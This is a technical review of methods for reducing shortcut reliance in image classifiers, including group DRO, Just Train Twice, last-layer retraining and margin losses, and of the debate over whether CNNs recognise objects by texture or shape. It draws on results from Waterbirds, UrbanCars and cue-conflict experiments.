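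In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used maps to study classes with few training images. They trained one network on a balanced set of photographs in 100 classes, and another on a version in which some classes were rare. The two networks' maps were very similar for common classes but much less similar for rare ones, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts. This evidence is indirect, because the maps may also differ if a network trained on few speedboats relies on the wrong part of the speedboat. They then trained the network to copy more reliable maps for its rare classes, scoring a map as more reliable if it was smooth and concentrated. However, a map that highlights a shortcut, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, would also meet both criteria.

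### Minimising the loss of the worst group

If the shortcut is known and labelled in the training images, one repair is to change what training minimises. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses on the images in group g)

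Here θ stands for the network's weights and n_g for the number of training images in group g. If the loss counts errors, the hypothetical Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background has a lower average loss than the one that uses only the bird (5% against 10%), but a higher maximum across groups (100% against 10%).

A large network can satisfy this objective by memorising every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with regularisation strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, either penalising large weights 10,000 times as heavily as usual or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

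| Regularisation | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Strong regularisation helps group DRO but hurts standard training. When a network can't fit all the training data, standard training sacrifices accuracy on rare groups because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO can't neglect them in this way because it minimises the loss on the worst group. With default regularisation, however, group DRO sometimes does no better than standard training. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in portraits and gender is the shortcut, both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

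Models also generalise less well on small groups than on large ones. Under group DRO with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest Waterbirds group (56 training images of waterbirds on land), but by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant to be tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training has to push the smallest group's loss lower.

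Much simpler methods may do nearly as well. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that sampling or weighting the data so that classes or groups count equally matched the specialised methods of the time. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

### Training twice

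Labelling the shortcut in every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a first network's mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early, before it has memorised the exceptions.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a final network on a dataset in which those images appear many times and all others once.

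On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with standard training, 86.7% with Just Train Twice and 91.4% with group DRO. Just Train Twice collects the training images that its first model misclassifies, and these included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the collected images, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

However, the enrichment figures that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 53% of the collection was waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Waterbirds are rare in the training set, so the first network was biased against them even on their usual background. Removing these images lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, while replacing every collected image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%. Just Train Twice therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, partly by correcting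 the imbalance between the two labels, and the particular images it finds hardly matter.

The method needs group labels for tuning, though not for training. To decide how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its mistakes, Liu and colleagues picked the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. A tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, was enough for this, but with a twentieth, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, it fell to 62.5%, below the 72.6% that standard training reached with worst-group tuning. A designer who has a validation set with group labels already knows what the shortcut is, so the method doesn't solve the problem of unknown shortcuts.

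### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and Just Train Twice retrain the whole network, which is unnecessary if the network already represents the intended feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether networks learn that feature by training them on Waterbirds and then showing them the same kind of birds on a plain grey background.

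| Background matches the bird in training | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

When the background was removed, even the network trained without any exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background classified the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The network had encoded information about the bird, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

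Kirichenko and colleagues' repair, deep feature reweighting, has two steps. The designer first trains the network as usual on all the data, then discards the last layer, freezes the rest and fits a new last layer to a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. The second step is logistic regression on the network's features. Kirichenko and colleagues used half of the validation images to choose the strength of a penalty that drops unhelpful features, then fitted ten such layers to different balanced subsets and averaged them.

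Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method uses more information than Just Train Twice because it fits the last layer to group-labelled images, which Just Train Twice uses only for tuning. The comparison also lists 89.1% for standard training on a balanced subset of the training images. That subset has at most 4 × 56 = 224 images, so a pretrained network needs very few examples if they are well chosen.

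Pretraining may explain part of this success, since ImageNet includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit (the shortcut) above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a new linear layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on it alone. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied completely on the digit in this last case.

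*Peel, Don't Whack* reports a clearer failure of last-layer retraining. For a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four strong shortcuts, full retraining on edited images gave 71.3% accuracy in the worst group. Retraining only the last layer on such images gave 19.0%, because the network had never learned to represent the animals well. With a pretrained network and photographs of birds, full retraining gave 98.2% and last-layer retraining gave 95.7%.

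LaBonte and Muthukumar note that these methods depend on assumptions that theory has yet to justify. Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature, and last-layer retraining assumes that it learns both. Their XOR theorem supports the first assumption in their setting. The theorem is evidence against the second when the shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly, because the shortcut then keeps the network from learning the intended XOR rule.

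### Pushing all images towards the same margin

Puli and colleagues changed the loss instead of the weighting of the images. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, which favours a shortcut that produces large margins on most images. Their margin-control losses fall until the margin reaches a certain level and then rise, which pushes all images towards the same margin. Equal margins can rule out the shortcut in a linear model, because using the shortcut raises the margin on images where it holds and lowers the margin on images where it fails.

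They tested four versions. Below, f is the network's output, m is the margin, ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)) is the usual loss, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). T, u and λ are tunable settings.

| Name | Loss for one image |
|---|---|
| σ-damp | ℓ(m × (1 − σ(m/T))) |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) up to m = u, then ℓ(2u − m) |
| marg-log | ℓ(m) + λ ln(1 + f²) |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λf² |

Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation, is the easiest to follow. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18, where the network gives the correct label a probability of about 76%. Greater confidence costs more in the penalty than it saves in cross-entropy. For σ-damp, the lowest loss is at a margin of about 1.28T. (Puli and colleagues give 0.278T, which is the value of the damped margin at that point.)

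When all methods were tuned with group labels, the four new losses gave worst-group accuracies of 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for standard training and 71.7% for Just Train Twice. Without group labels, the new losses reached 74.5–78.7%, compared with 69.1% for standard training and 71.7% for Just Train Twice. These figures are averages over only two runs each, and they are well below what last-layer retraining achieves with group labels. The main advantage of the new losses is that the designer doesn't have to know the shortcut.

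On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of standard training also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues argue that this happens because large values of both make training unstable enough to keep margins from growing. Almost any repair can therefore look good when compared with a poorly tuned baseline.

### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work compares the methods side by side, and some of it avoids group labels even in tuning. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared 24 existing methods with their own, MARLA, which makes a small correction to an already trained network. They set aside a fifth of the training images and gave more weight to those where the network assigned a low probability to the correct label. They then found the few directions in the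 network's features along which these weighted images varied most, and learned a correction to the class scores that used only those directions.

Without group labels, MARLA reached 90.1% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, and an ensemble method called DPE reached 91.0%. Retraining the whole last layer with the same weights gave only 82.0%, so MARLA's restriction to a few directions helped. MARLA was best on five of the seven datasets, which also included text and patient records. On chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, so most of MARLA's gain may have come from correcting for rare diagnoses rather than removing a shortcut.

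The next table collects worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from several comparisons. Dashes mark methods that a comparison did not include.

| Comparison | Standard | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Last layer | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 91.4% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Puli and colleagues, group labels for tuning | 70.8% | – | 71.7% | – | 75.9–80.5% (margin control) |
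| Gourabathina and colleagues, no group labels | 69.1% | – | 71.2% | 89.0% | 90.1% (MARLA) |
| *Peel, Don't Whack* | 74.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 92.2% | 94.0% (exact edits) |

Results for Just Train Twice range from 71% to 87%, so a difference of a few points between methods in different papers is little evidence that one is better. Results for last-layer retraining are more consistent. The 94.0% in the bottom row comes from retraining on images in which the researcher had replaced the background without changing the bird, which is possible only because Waterbirds was made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds.

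Most of these tests used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which is small by current standards. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says it is unclear how to reduce shortcuts when fine-tuning a model that someone else pretrained on a large general dataset. Last-layer methods use little enough compute to be practical for such models, but they can't add a feature that the model didn't learn in pretraining, a limit that Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge for MARLA.

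### When repairing one shortcut makes another worse

Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, but real photographs usually contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found on UrbanCars and ImageNet that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others, which they compared to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. For example, *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that on UrbanCars, Just Train Twice closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds, but the gap caused by misleading companion objects widened to 16.4 points.

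The same work explains how this can happen even if the network gives the remaining shortcut no extra weight. Suppose the cues are independent and a linear model has learned from unlimited data. A cue that is right with probability p then adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the margin when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong. In an invented example, the vehicle is right 90% of the time (a contribution of 2.20), the background 95% (2.94) and the companion object 85% (1.73). The table shows the margin on images where the vehicle points to the right answer, with a negative margin meaning an error.

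| Misleading cue | No repair | Companion repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 |
| Background only | 0.99 | **−0.75** | 3.93 |
| Companion only | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| Both | **−2.48** | **−0.75** | 0.46 |

Repairing the companion object creates a new error in the second row, because the companion no longer helps the vehicle outweigh the misleading background. A tester would see a larger background gap and might conclude that the network now relied more on the background, although the background's weight hadn't changed. The worst case still improves, from −2.48 to −0.75. Repairing the background alone makes every margin positive, because the vehicle then outweighs the only remaining shortcut.

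Real networks showed the same pattern when birds had a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. Repairing only the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Repairing only the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 85.8% with only the watermark repaired, to 93.4% with only the background repaired, and to 98.2% with both repaired. Accuracy changed in the same directions in fine-tuned CLIP models.

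Li, Evtimov and colleagues proposed a method called Last Layer Ensemble to handle several shortcuts at once. *MiMu* (2025) reduces multiple shortcuts in transformers but does not aim to eliminate them, and it leaves open how shortcuts interact.

### Shortcuts nobody has named

Group DRO protects only the groups on its list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any such division of the data has at least one group for which one of two things is true if it is left off the list. Either the standard model was already among the best for the remaining groups, so group DRO offers them no improvement, or some solution that is best for the listed groups does worse than standard training on the missing one. The theorem doesn't show which group is at risk or how large the harm is.

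As in the stars and moons example, the training data alone can't always show which feature will keep working. Identifying that feature then requires other information, such as group labels, data from a second environment, or edits that someone knows don't affect the label.

Generative models could in principle supply those edits. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a vision-language model captions images that are hard and easy for a classifier, and a language model uses the differences to list suspected shortcuts. An image editor then removes or adds each suspected feature, a second vision-language model checks the result, and the classifier trains on the accepted images. The first stage worked well, identifying the background in Waterbirds and both shortcuts in UrbanCars from the classifier's mistakes alone.

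The editing was much weaker. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 80.0% with generated edits, compared with 93.5% when the system could choose from a library of exact edits. On UrbanCars the figures were 72.0% and 94.1%. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background. On CelebA, where the suspected cue was gender, the system did no better than standard training.

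Edits that damage the object are rarer but more harmful. To imitate them, the researcher pasted in a bird of the wrong kind and kept the old label. When training addressed the background but not the watermark, putting these mislabeled birds in 5% of the images lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network had learned from them that the bird was unreliable, and it could still use the watermark instead.

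## Do networks recognise objects by texture where people use shape?

Researchers can remove a background or a watermark from a photograph without altering the object. Surface texture, such as fur or bark, is harder to separate from shape, and in ordinary photographs both predict the label. People rely mainly on shape. A child who learns a new word for an object tends to apply it to other things of the same shape, even if their colour or texture is different. A network that relied on texture instead would fail on objects with unusual surfaces and would be a doubtful model of human vision.

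### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these images by style transfer, in which an optimiser adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activity inside a trained network matches that of two photographs in different ways. For the first photograph, say of a cat, the activity has to match at each position. For the second, say a close-up of elephant skin, the optimiser matches only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions. The sum discards where each pattern occurs, so the new image takes on the look of the skin without its layout.

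The source pictures were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was often many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in all. They left 80 images out of the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category.

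Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons to show which category they saw. The researchers told them that no answer was right or wrong. The researchers also gave the same images to four networks trained on ImageNet and translated their answers into the 16 categories.

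The shape bias score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a later experiment in which a ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. On 1,200 images, that makes about 140 shape answers and 581 texture answers, so the score is 140/(140 + 581), or 19%. The other 479 answers matched neither category and don't affect the score.

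People scored 95.9% in the original experiment. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar bias.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture was responsible for the texture bias by training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which they made by giving every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. In these images, shape still predicts the label but texture doesn't. The trained network had a shape bias score of 81%, so the architecture can learn to favour shape.

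### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

Ordinary ImageNet training may produce a texture bias because texture is enough for the task. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a classifier that can't use an object's overall shape. It scores each small, overlapping image patch separately for how strongly it supports each of the 1,000 classes, then averages the scores regardless of where the patches are.

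BagNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of the images when it used patches 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel image. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. Stylised images were much harder for BagNet. After training on them, the 33-pixel version reached 48.9%, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50.

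BagNet shows that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but other networks could still use more. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested VGG-16 on pictures that kept the texture of the originals but scrambled their layout. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these pictures very hard to recognise. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, so this result may not apply to them. In a second test, they covered several patches that were more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16's output changed by roughly the sum of the changes from covering each patch separately. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the image more.

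Local evidence isn't necessarily texture, however, because a small patch can also contain a shape. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks, and tench by the angler's fingers against a greenish background.

### Cropping, colour and blur

Hermann and colleagues looked to training for the source of the texture bias. They first tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape. One test used images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

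They then suspected that random cropping contributed to the texture bias. In this standard step, the network is trained on a different part of each photograph every time, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A small crop cuts through the object's outline but leaves its texture intact. When they used centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

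Changing the look of the training images had a larger effect. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape bias score | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
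| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The training objective and the architecture had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues concluded that people and networks may differ mainly because they see different data. But designers choose how to crop and blur the training images, so part of the bias comes from the training procedure rather than the ImageNet photographs.

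Researchers could also recover more shape information from the networks' later layers than their answers reflected. This resembles the Waterbirds result, in which a network represented the bird well but gave too much weight to the background.

### Scores since 2018

Later models scored higher, and some came close to people.

| Observer | Year of the test | Shape bias score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2018 | 22% |
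| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 2018 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 with the strongest changes above | 2019 | 62% |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 87% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 2024 | about 60% |
| Vision-language models that answer questions | 2024 | 53–74% |
| People | 2018 | 96% |

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, had the highest shape bias recorded for a vision model. Shape bias measures how often a model classifies an object by its shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. ViT-22B had trained on about four billion images before its final training on ImageNet, so the score can't be credited to size or architecture alone.

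The figures for vision-language models come from Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* They observe that most of these models scored higher than CLIP, which many of them use to process images, and conclude that language changes how a model uses visual cues. The evidence is less clear when they compare each model with its own image encoder. Of 11 models, two scored significantly higher than their encoder, two scored significantly lower, and seven did not differ significantly.

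Instructions also affect the score. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's score between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the question. People responded to instructions too, but still favoured shape. When Geirhos and colleagues asked a separate group to ignore shape and name the texture, the group's score was about 70%.

Other tests of vision-language models have given conflicting results. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that the models rely on texture more than shape, unlike people. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that models responded more like people. They gave an object an invented name, altered the object and asked whether the name still applied. People and the five models were less willing to keep the name after a change of shape than after a change of texture, although the models accepted more changes overall. Image generators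 made these changes in steps, and a step in shape may have altered the object more than a step in texture.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with the help of language rely more on shape when tested on cue-conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet.

### Three objections to the cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the original experiment favoured texture for networks and shape for people.

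Their main objection is that style transfer copies more than texture. A picture made with a clock "texture" also contains small clock-like contours and colours from the clock image. A network that answers "clock" may therefore have recognised a small shape.

They also object that the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A network that adds up evidence over all positions therefore receives much more evidence for the texture. Two other experiments support this. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves found a weaker texture bias in networks when they filled an object's silhouette with texture on a white background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that every model it tested shifted towards shape as the background texture became fainter. People had strongly favoured shape even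 with the original images, so the imbalance can explain only part of the difference between people and networks.

The last objection is that the icons people clicked showed the outlines of objects, which may have prompted people to look for a matching outline. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own experiment, but they didn't use images with conflicting cues, so their results can't show how much the icons had raised the human score.

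### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose removing a cue from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories of the same kind. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts whole, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, which they call local shape.

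Twenty people took part. The table shows the accuracy that each observer kept, as a percentage of its accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 93% | 95% | 65% |
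| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the parts of an image were broken up than when its textures were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. Modern networks did not all benefit equally, and EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid.

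However, the 80% and the 28% come from changes of unequal strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling the 6 × 6 tiles left only about 18% of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if smoothing had removed more of the texture.

Shuffling the tiles also creates new edges where they meet. In a 224-pixel image, each tile of the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch has only 5 × 5 possible positions inside a tile, so only about 2% of all possible patches fit entirely within one. The rest contain a seam between unrelated pieces. A classifier like BagNet, which ignores where its patches are, would therefore receive mostly damaged evidence. A large loss in this test could come from reliance on the contours of parts or from sensitivity to seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling creates such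 artefacts.

Comparing people with networks on the same altered pictures avoids the problem of unequal changes, and this comparison partly supports the older claim. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by 20%. The network depended on texture less than on local shape, but much more than people did.

The importance of each cue also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues applied the method to other kinds of images, networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied most on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Texture may well be the intended feature for recognising fields or housing estates from above.

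Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, went further and removed everything except an object's silhouette. They tested 26 vision-language models, none newer than 2025, and report a consistent collapse in accuracy. The average accuracy of 16 open models fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on ImageNet objects, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a collection of thin objects. On a task of naming 1,160 Pokémon characters, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 23.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65.1% to 53.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 27.6% to 27.4%. The loss varies too much to count as a universal weakness. It also can't be attributed to the missing texture alone, because a silhouette also lacks colour, background and every contour inside the outline.

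### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that people often can't tell what the cue-conflict images contain. They asked participants to name either the shape or the texture and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

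They object to the score itself because a ratio hides how well a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score, 80%, as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

The result also depends on which answers are allowed. Kim and colleagues tested several convolutional networks, whose top answer out of all 1,000 classes matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, on average. When only the benchmark's own categories were allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape matches made up 16% of the answers that matched either shape or texture in the first case, and 40% in the second.

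Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate images for each cue. The shape images come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images come from ten classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. A model's sensitivity to a cue is the average, across that cue's images, of 1 divided by the correct label's rank among all 1,000 labels. If the correct label ranks first, second and tenth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. People agreed much better on these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

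On REFINED-BIAS, texture accounted for 49% of a standard ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, compared with a texture share of 77% on the cue-conflict images. But the two cues never compete in this test, and they come from different classes. Harder textures or easier shapes would have shifted the balance, so the 49% doesn't show that the network has no preference when the cues disagree.

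A network's separate sensitivities to shape and texture are more informative than their ratio, as an experiment with quantisation shows. Quantisation stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision from 32 bits to 2, the networks became worse at recognising both shape and texture, and their ImageNet accuracy fell. Their results on the cue-conflict test nevertheless showed a growing preference for shape.

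### Shading and unusual views

Besides its outline, an object's shading, inner contours and the shadows it casts on itself indicate its three-dimensional form. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, put unrelated textures on computer models of objects and rendered 120,000 images from many viewpoints, with and without shading and shadows.

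People recognised the shapes much better than any of the networks did. The difference was smaller when the images included shading and shadows, so tests that show only an outline exaggerate the networks' difficulty with shape. These cues helped people mainly when they saw an object from an unusual angle, where the outline is least informative, but helped networks most on standard views.

Cutler and colleagues think that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Photographs usually show objects from standard views, so the networks may instead have had little training on shading at unusual angles.

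### Preference and reliance

A network prefers one cue over another if its answer matches that cue when the two disagree. It relies on a cue to the extent that it loses accuracy when the cue is missing. A network can prefer one cue but rely more on the other, so the results of Geirhos and colleagues and those of Burgert and colleagues can both be right.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category. An object's outline contributes 1 unit, small contours such as those of ears and eyes contribute 3, and surface texture contributes 1.5. The network names the category with the most evidence, if that category has at least 2 units.

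| Image | Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5.5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with its texture removed | 4 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with only its texture left | 1.5 | 0 | None |
| Cat outline, elephant texture, half the small contours from each | 2.5 | 3 | Elephant |
| Cat outline, elephant texture, all the small contours from the cat | 4 | 1.5 | Cat |

This network relies mainly on small contours and does not need texture. It still gives the texture answer in the fourth row because style transfer copied some of the elephant's contours along with its skin. If the researchers had transferred only the skin, as in the last row, the network would have answered "cat".

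A network can prefer texture without relying on it, even when texture and shape cues are perfectly separate. If texture supplied 3 units of evidence and shape 2, and 2 were enough for recognition, the network would choose texture whenever the cues conflicted but would still recognise an ordinary object after losing either one.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that standard ImageNet-trained networks usually classify cue-conflict images by the transferred texture, and that they depend more than people do on both texture and small local contours. Neither the shape bias score nor the shuffled tiles can settle whether these networks also use the way an object's parts fit together.

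### Does a higher shape bias score make a network more robust?

The results from Geirhos and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that increasing the shape bias improves robustness. They used ImageNet-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog, and measured an average corruption error, where lower is better. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 76.7. The network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape bias score of 81%, had an error of 77.3. Its error was lower for noise but higher for most kinds of blur and for JPEG compression. Training on ordinary and stylised images together reduced the error much further, to 69.3, but the greater variety of training images could explain this improvement without any role for shape.

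Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues as evidence that training on stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias. They also cite 2024 work by Gavrikov and Keuper, in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well networks generalised.

The experiments of Hermann and colleagues support the same conclusion. Distorting the colours raised the shape bias score by 6 points and accuracy on sketches by almost 6. The remaining changes raised the score by another 36 points but accuracy on sketches by only 2.4. If the preference for shape were driving the improvement, accuracy should have risen more when the score rose more.

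A high score can also come with new weaknesses. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained an ordinary image classifier partly to copy a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so emphasises edges. The classifier favoured shape more on cue-conflict images and coped better with fine-grained noise. But its accuracy on undamaged photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, and it suffered more than the ordinary network from heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges. Kihara and colleagues describe the change as a shift in preference and don't claim that the classifier relies less on texture.

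ViT-22B had a record shape bias score and the best robustness in a set of tests that compares models with people. Its size and its four billion training images could have produced both results.

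## Do networks use the overall arrangement of an object's parts?

A network can get a high shape bias score without recognising whole shapes. A cue-conflict image with the shape of a cat contains ears, paws and a tail as well as the cat's outline. A network that recognises these parts separately, and ignores where they are, will classify the image as a cat, which counts as a shape response. It would give the same answer if the paws were above the ears. Such a network is sensitive to local shape but not to configural shape, the arrangement of an object's parts.

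Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, confirmed across 86 networks that the shape-bias score rises when the background texture is removed, even though the network and the object's shape stay the same. They also computed attribution maps for a ResNet-50 that has a high shape bias because it was trained on stylised images. The maps often highlighted small, richly textured fragments instead of the whole object.

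### Scrambled silhouettes

In a black silhouette, the contour is almost the only clue to what the object is. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on photographs had become sensitive to small differences in shape and named about 40% of silhouettes correctly. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) investigated whether recognizing silhouettes in this way depends on the whole contour or only on pieces of it.

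Researchers tested VGG-19 on 40 black silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 20 of them. This fell to 7 when the silhouettes were white on black, and to 3 when only a thin outline remained. Some of the errors suggested that the network relied on local contours. For a silhouette of a bear simplified to mostly straight lines, its guesses included "warplane" and "stretcher".

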